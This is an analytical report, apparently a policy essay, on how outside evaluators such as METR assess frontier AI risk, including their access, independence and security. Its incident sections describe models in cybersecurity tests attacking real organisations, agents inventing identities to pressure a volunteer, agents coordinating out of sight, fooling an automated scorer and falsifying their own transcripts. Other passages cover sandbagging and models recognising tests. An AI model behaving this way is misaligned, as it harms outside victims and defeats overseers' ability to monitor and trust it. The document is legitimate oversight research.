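An evaluator can agree with a risk report's conclusion without finding the case for it adequate. The difference matters because developers reuse their arguments, and a flawed argument that happened to reach the right answer for Opus 4.6 may reach the wrong one for a stronger model. Someone who reads only that "METR agrees" would miss this warning. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) included both the criticism and the agreement in his heading on the October 2026 review: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

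Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic was very unlikely. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The main reason weakens with each new model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also said, with unusual frankness for reviewers, that they were not confident their own methods would have detected a higher risk. That doubt greatly limits how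 much their agreement is worth.

In the last review, in November 2026, METR had much deeper access, and it disagreed with Anthropic over a small difference in a very uncertain number. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The deeper access let METR correct a false impression of precision, but METR still had no method precise enough to show whether the true figure was above or below two.

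### Why a clean result can mislead

The doubt that Jurkovic and colleagues expressed applies to any reassuring result. Such a result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test.

Consider a hypothetical evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models pass the evaluator's test 99% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But if dangerous models pass 90% of the time, because the test is poor or because they recognise that they are being tested, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. The evaluator has then learned almost nothing, even though the published result would look the same.

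One cause is that some tests are too easy. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it cannot do some dangerous task, which requires tests that the model fails. Once the model solves nearly every task, the test is "saturated" and no longer shows whether the model's ability ends just above the hardest task or far beyond it. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with less conviction. When tests saturate, developers must use softer evidence, such as the staff survey that METR criticised in May.

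Behavioural tests can also be too easy if they never put the model in situations where it would misbehave. Four models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

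A second cause is poor elicitation. Eliciting a capability means getting a model's best performance through good instructions, tools and enough computing time. If evaluators do this poorly, the model gets a low score that readers may mistake for the limit of its ability. METR raised this problem about Opus 4, which Anthropic had found often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, could make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It did not think this made the model dangerous, because the set-up would be impractical and sabotage would take far more than an hour's work. But the same gap between measured and achievable performance could matter a great deal for a model close to a threshold.

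A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that its training for reliable performance would make this very difficult. METR answered that Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail to support the claim, because training on short tasks might do little to prevent sandbagging on long ones.

Test recognition, or "evaluation awareness", is harder to fix. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind don't help if the model recognises those too. In March, METR recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

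Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but realism has its own dangers, as the cybersecurity tests of 2026 showed.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

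All three cases were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

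The outside vendor in all three cases was Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. The misconfiguration was in Irregular's evaluation environment, and Anthropic blamed it on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It assigned some of these failures to both companies but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Its account does not settle which company should have closed the connection, and Irregular told Axios that it was still investigating.

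The fault also went unnoticed for about half a year. The additional incident that Anthropic found in August dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in an exercise by the same vendor, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular also operated the environments behind an incident that Meta disclosed and a separate one involving OpenAI. When several developers rely on one specialist, a weakness in its procedures can affect all of them at once.

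Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it revised this view, finding that the models had read the evidence selectively and pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that, with hindsight, it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements as evidence of what they believed. The misconfiguration that let the models reach real systems does not fully explain why they attacked them.

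The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, though it had given its agents internet access deliberately. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did this and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do at their best. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

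Some of AISI's mistakes were in how it designed the evaluation. In some runs, misleading instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, so it did not discover activity that began on 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

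These cases show a conflict between two parts of competence, valid measurement and containment. Validly measuring what a model can do at its best requires realistic targets and no safeguards, but both increase the damage when containment fails. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

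The incidents also gave researchers rare records of how models behaved on the real internet, which they could compare with behaviour in a test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

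That statement was true in the copy, so Anthropic was cautious about what the 30% meant for real networks, where a model might hold back or wrongly decide that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the original incident, when it was false. When Anthropic edited the record to give clearer signs that the setting was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's remarks about whether it is in a test are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, and evaluators will not solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test.

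### Evaluators' own security

Evaluators have things that thieves want, including access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outsiders had tried to get into its systems.

In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server's application, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the flaw, took a key to publicly available models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work involves heavy usage and many spurious errors, and because nobody was paying a bill.

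In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up access. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have held no sensitive data, but it included some from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers did not discover the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

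METR called these near-misses and responded by hiring a security lead, separating its public systems from its internal ones and adding alerts for unusual usage. Its disclosure of failures that had caused little harm counts in its favour. But the May exposure involved the kind of material developers most want protected, and luck seems to have played some part in the outcome. Weak security at an evaluator also gives developers a legitimate reason to limit what they share.

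### Too few people to do the work

Few people have all the skills this work requires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Because one organisation may lack some of this expertise, they suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and warn that the field must grow quickly without lowering its quality. Doing both is difficult because there are so few experienced people to train or assess newcomers.

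The demand for METR shows how few qualified evaluators there are. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks. AISI, a government institute with its own technical staff, planned to have the same nonprofit review an incident at AISI. METR had also investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, and it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and evaluating new models. An error or blind spot at METR could therefore affect much of the public evidence on frontier risk.

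Money alone will not soon fix the shortage of skilled evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Funding on that scale can pay for salaries and computing, but training people to spot flaws in a developer's argument takes time. New laws will add to the demand for such people. Illinois, for example, calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence", which few candidates can yet show for frontier AI.

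### Is there anything to be competent in?

A sceptic could object that "demonstrated competence" means little here, because an auditor can hardly be good at measuring something nobody knows how to measure. An accountant can be competent because accounting standards define what correct accounts look like, but no equivalent exists for the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. Cotra calls the science of that risk "nascent" and thinks no company makes public safety claims covering all the important questions about it.

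One response is to set standards for parts of the work. STREAM, for example, a standard for reporting AI evaluations, sets out what a developer should disclose about a test so that outsiders can judge the result. Such a standard can exist before experts agree on which tests are best, and it makes careless work easier to spot. But good reporting does not make a method valid. An evaluator could document a saturated test perfectly and still learn nothing about the upper limit of a model's ability.

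METR's reviews support a stronger reply. METR didn't need a settled science of misalignment to find that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer or concluded too much from a small sample. Evaluators don't need one to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, either. They can already be competent, or incompetent, at this kind of work. A verdict on overall risk is harder to defend, and Jurkovic and colleagues offered theirs only as a best guess.

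Outsiders also need to tell a competent evaluator from a poor one, which is one reason Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence. She gives METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as an example and thinks a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as she can. Although the report had a methodology appendix, it left out METR's prompts and code, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but not fully repeat its analysis.

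## Access that the developer grants and can withdraw

Even a competent evaluator can only reach conclusions its access supports. For frontier models, the developer usually decides how much access the evaluator gets, often in a contract that outsiders never see. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers who shared more could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

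METR was open about this problem in its earliest work. In a statement reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

### What each kind of access supports

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can learn |
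|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | How the model behaves on the requests sent |
| Raw reasoning text | Read the working notes behind an answer | Why the model seems to have acted as it did |
| Versions without safeguards | Query a model that doesn't block dangerous requests | What the model can do if its safeguards fail |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a little training removes its caution or brings out hidden ability |
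| Weights and internals | Inspect and alter the numbers that make up the model | Whether it has failures that ordinary queries would probably miss |
| Documents, data and staff | Read internal records and question the people who built the model | How the developer trains, uses and guards the model |

People can easily overestimate how much queries show about a model's safety. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no dangerous answer. The evaluator can then say, with 95% confidence, that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. If the model handles a million such requests a day, it could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

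Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them query the model. "White-box" access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal calculations. With these, an auditor can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer, look for the internal causes of a behaviour, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training methods, data and the developer's own test results, which help them decide where to look.

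The argument that queries alone can rule out little is convincing. But white-box access would not settle every question, because researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights. An auditor who searched the weights and found nothing would still have to explain how good the search was.

Fine-tuning helps detect sandbagging. If brief training on good answers sharply raises a model's score, the original score probably understated what the model could do. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone who stole the model could remove its refusals.

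Raw reasoning text can change an evaluator's view of why a model did something. Early accounts of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the motive as stealing the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research later read the models' reasoning and concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Reasoning text is still imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

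Evaluators sometimes need access to a model without safeguards to do their own work. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the attack, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters initially interfered. OpenAI then let METR use Sol without the filters, and METR called this access crucial.

Documents let an evaluator check a developer's reasoning, but the evaluator has to know which version it is reviewing. Anthropic gave METR two successive versions of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed both and promised an updated review if Anthropic's public text changed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

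Developers grant a different mix of these kinds of access each time. For example, the access METR listed for its evaluation of Sol did not include fine-tuning or weights.

### How long evaluators get

Short testing windows limit what an evaluator can do with any kind of access, and they were already a concern in 2025. That September, the UK's AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, and Apollo Research had less than a week. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.5 in November, AISI tested for eight days. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had one week, including at least two or three days of deliberate attacks on the model.

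The known testing windows for 2026 are similarly short. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, as miclchen records, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These cases involve different evaluators and tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they show that evaluators can still get only days to test a model before release, even when the developer cooperates.

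An evaluator with only a few days can mostly just run tests it has already built. It has little time to improve the model's set-up, investigate a strange result or design a follow-up test, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. Developers have allowed more time for work that isn't tied to a launch, such as METR's three-week tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI.

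### Four companies and a silent exit

In May 2026 METR published the results of a procedure that gave developers less control over the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
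2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

No company had the right to veto the public report or block METR's conclusions about the industry, though each could remove its own confidential facts. METR called the lack of a veto a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval.

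METR also listed the procedure's weaknesses, including that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for the report. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. The published report names four participants, and it would have named the same number if six had started and the two with the worst results had left. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

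Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

METR also made some concessions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR explained that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, but said it still stood by its conclusions.

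METR's relationships with companies may have influenced which claims it treated as weak or irrelevant. Leaving out a claim that is both is good editing, but readers cannot see the claims METR omitted. One reader commented below the report's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Those relationships also give outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a chart of cases in which AI agents overstepped their instructions, drawn from public documents, METR's own tests, and incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. A company that expected harsh treatment might stop volunteering such incidents.

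The absence of a veto did not become standard practice. A month later, OpenAI still required approval of METR's text on Sol.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model OpenAI calls HPIM, and most of the rest ran on Sol. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, over a week after it began, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

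OpenAI investigated the incident itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI also invited in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

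OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why. They did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The period also excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

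OpenAI said the period started when a model first gained administrator access to the software that agents later used as a message board, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside METR's remit.

METR had publicly described the access that such investigations need, so its list can be compared with what OpenAI provided.

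| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 80 transcripts at first and about 1,300 by the end |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how training produced the behaviour was out of scope |
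| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

The original plan was a single two-day visit. Afterward, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back. On the second visit, METR estimated how much of the agents' activity it had seen by trying to trace a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. It could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then collected many more transcripts for a third visit, after which METR could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

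The extra access changed the findings, because METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small experiments.

Being open about gaps in its evidence seems to have helped METR get more evidence. It had told OpenAI it would accept the narrower data if it could describe the limitations clearly, and OpenAI held the third visit to address limitations that METR had noted. Such openness gives an evaluator some leverage, but only over a developer that wants the published report to look thorough.

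OpenAI also had considerable influence over the text. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. It removed some context about how HPIM was trained and used. OpenAI returned comments or redactions over four rounds, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

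In a footnote, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission helps readers see where the pressure acted, but they cannot compare the published text with what METR would have written otherwise.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR published the outside investigators' 91-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no remit to confirm its claims.

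Critics objected mainly to the limits OpenAI set. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days on site, withheld the main model and excluded events before and after the attack. He also cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought the method would fail catastrophically in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had invited the team back twice.

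The return visits partly address the complaint about time. OpenAI's explanation for withholding HPIM was that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances.

The criticism of METR's scope is the hardest to answer. The public most needed outside judgement on why OpenAI failed to stop the attack and whether its fixes would work, but METR's remit excluded both questions. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Covino and colleagues thought existing state laws were unlikely to compel answers, because the incident probably fell below their reporting thresholds. The public therefore relied on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

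### When an evaluator would hold back

A developer can threaten to withdraw METR's access but not its funding, which comes from donations. A simple model shows how a threat to access might affect what an evaluator publishes.

Let V be the value of publishing an adverse finding, p the added chance that publication will cost the evaluator its access, and F the value of that future access. An evaluator that weighs only these things will publish if:

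V > p × F

The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Situation | V | p | F | p × F | Does the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can exclude the evaluator at will | 10 | 30% | 50 | 15 | No |
| The same, but the finding is very serious | 40 | 30% | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| The evaluator has a legal right of access | 10 | 4% | 50 | 2 | Yes |
| Excluding the evaluator would damage the developer's reputation | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5 | Yes |

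The evaluator in the first row need not be corrupt, since it may care only about public safety and reasonably believe that it will do more good by keeping its access. The second row shows that an evaluator would still publish evidence of imminent catastrophe despite the threat. But it might leave out findings of moderate importance, such as careless testing or an exaggerated claim, which over several years could reveal a great deal about a developer.

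A legal right of access, such as one in an audit law like Illinois's, makes exclusion much less likely. It doesn't reduce p to zero, because a developer could still delay documents or give unhelpful answers. If the law lets the developer choose its auditor, the developer could also hire someone else next time. The right protects the auditor best if it doesn't depend on reappointment.

A developer is less likely to exclude an evaluator if doing so would damage the developer's reputation. Suppose the developer would gain 8 by getting rid of a troublesome evaluator. It would go ahead if nobody would notice and the damage would be only 1, but it would keep the evaluator if customers and governments would notice and the damage would be 12. An evaluator that expects its exclusion to be noticed can publish with less fear. The Frontier Risk Report's silent exit worked against this protection because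 it let a company leave without the public noticing.

The model leaves out some important things. An evaluator may also lose access to other developers, which makes F larger, and METR's worry about discouraging future invitations was partly about this. But an evaluator that never criticises anyone will lose credibility, which gives developers less reason to invite it. In practice, an evaluator is also more likely to soften a finding than to suppress it completely.

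There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and in October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. But this is only one case, and Anthropic may be unusually tolerant of criticism. A developer that would react badly may never invite METR at all.

### Why developers limit access

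Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what outsiders see, such as protecting trade secrets. Even a model's raw reasoning can reveal something about how the company trains its models. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI's redactions on these grounds included part of a name that one agent had given itself. Outsiders cannot judge whether such a redaction was necessary.

Security is a stronger reason, because an evaluator with sensitive access gives thieves another target. METR (2026) believed the attackers who probed its systems in May may have been seeking access to frontier models. Evaluation itself can cause harm, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests.

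Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR warns its staff that the name of a calendar event may appear on a meeting-room display, and that a bet on a public prediction market may give away what they know. Even saying that METR does not have access to one model can help a listener work out which model it can access.

METR therefore sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with or when the evaluation will take place. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR also describes a separate scheme for company data, which treats hidden reasoning and models without safeguards as sensitive, and training methods, release dates and internal incidents as more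 sensitive still.

These precautions make it safer for developers to share more, but they also restrict what well-informed people can say. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. A METR researcher who has seen a developer's weak safeguards may be less free to criticise them than a journalist who has only heard rumours. This makes METR's official reports more important, and developers have some control over what goes into them.

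Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. They also want access to be proportional to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to support, so an auditor making a narrow claim would not need to see everything.

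The Hugging Face case shows that on-site review is practical but limits what evaluators can do. OpenAI showed METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which it might never have sent outside the company. But METR could work with them only during its visits, and it could not rerun some of its earlier analyses on the full data. A longer stay, or a right to return, would reduce this problem without the data leaving the building.

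Reviewing material on site doesn't require publishing less. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give a full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, even when the public sees only a summary. If a regulator can keep a fact confidential, a developer's wish to hide it from competitors is a weak reason to withhold it from the regulator.

### Testing without permission

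Researchers can avoid some of these restrictions by testing a model without asking its developer, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. If a developer releases its model's weights for download, anyone can test and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot take back copies that people already have. For a closed model, the researcher needs an account, which the developer can suspend.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the threat of account suspension or legal action discourages useful research. Terms of service often forbid behaviour that safety tests require, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions, and a researcher who does this in good faith can look just like an attacker. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue good-faith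 researchers who follow set rules, and a technical one, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension.

In the earlier model, a safe harbour lowers p for people who have no relationship with the developer. It could also let a wider range of people test systems, since academics and independent researchers would not need an invitation. But it wouldn't give them raw reasoning, internal documents or unreleased models. It therefore helps most with dangers that arise from public use, and hardly helps outsiders learn what a developer's own agents are doing before release.

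Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for research and auditing, provided that people follow established best practices and that anyone harmed still has a remedy. The second condition has become more important since AISI's test agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in July 2026. A developer can promise not to sue a researcher for testing its model, but it cannot waive the claims of an outsider whose systems the model attacks.

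## Independence and how to test for it

An evaluator with secure access could still be lenient with a developer that pays it, employs friends of its staff or edits its reports. Accountants have long dealt with this problem, and their international code of ethics divides independence into two parts. An auditor has independence of mind if no outside influence distorts her professional judgement. She has independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would trust that judgement.

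An evaluator can be impartial without appearing so, and vice versa. Someone married to a developer's chief executive might test its models fairly, while someone with no visible ties might soften a finding because he hopes the developer will hire him. Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly deal with things they can check, such as payments, shares, jobs and contracts.

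METR's conflict-of-interest policy tests how a potential conflict would look to outsiders. Staff must write down its full details and ask whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). This is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it, and they may overestimate how much strangers trust them. Bak-Coleman thinks much of the field would fail the test.

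### Five kinds of independence

| Kind | Test question | Example with one kind present and another missing |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Would the evaluator lose income if the developer disliked its findings? | METR took no company money for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, but Anthropic could veto publication (editorial independence missing) |
| Organisational | Can the developer choose, instruct or dismiss the people who run the evaluator? | Apollo Research has its own board but generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay (financial independence weaker) |
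| Personal | Does anyone on the team have shares, a possible job or a close relationship at the developer? | A hypothetical academic has none of these, but the developer funds her laboratory (financial independence missing) |
| Editorial | Who has the last word on the published text? | No company could veto METR's Frontier Risk Report, but some METR staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees (personal independence weaker) |
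| Intellectual | Could the evaluator conclude that its own method, or the framework it applies, is wrong? | A hypothetical newcomer had no part in designing safety frameworks but owns the developer's shares (personal independence missing) |

A remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for another. More donations would not have removed Anthropic's veto over METR's review in March 2026, which came with a non-disclosure agreement and a pilot project. Anthropic did not use the veto. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact sensitive facts but not block a whole review.

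METR also removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its first draft after Anthropic revised its own report. METR listed the removed issues in an appendix, so readers can judge whether Anthropic's changes had dealt with them or the removals were a concession.

### Who pays METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier-company employees. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. METR announced about $71 million in commitments in August 2026, so it does not need money from any developer.

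Developers give METR free use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth, less than 1% of those commitments. METR could probably afford to pay for its use of public models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to sell it. The free usage therefore matters mainly because it is part of the access that developers control.

METR's government funding may also affect its independence. The UK's AISI is one of its supporters, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. AISI also planned to have METR review the July incident involving AISI's own test agents. METR is more financially independent of OpenAI than of AISI, so a rule that covered only company money would miss the more obvious conflict here.

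Apollo Research began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that provides a legal home for others' work. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for investors but also commits to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

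Apollo set aside one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is free to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The seat gives the board an independent voice, but being free to favour the mission is a weaker safeguard than being able to block the other two directors.

Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, on the grounds that a healthy evaluation industry needs proper pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets some limits:

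- Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules exclude payment for a good result, but they don't remove the wish to be hired again, a familiar problem when a company pays for its own credit rating. The strength of that wish depends on how much of Apollo's income comes from each developer, and Apollo lists no fees in its policy. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a pilot in which six of its staff are working inside OpenAI for four months, but does not name a payer. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on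 the companies they assess. Publishing the share of revenue from the largest client would help, and would reveal little about any one contract.

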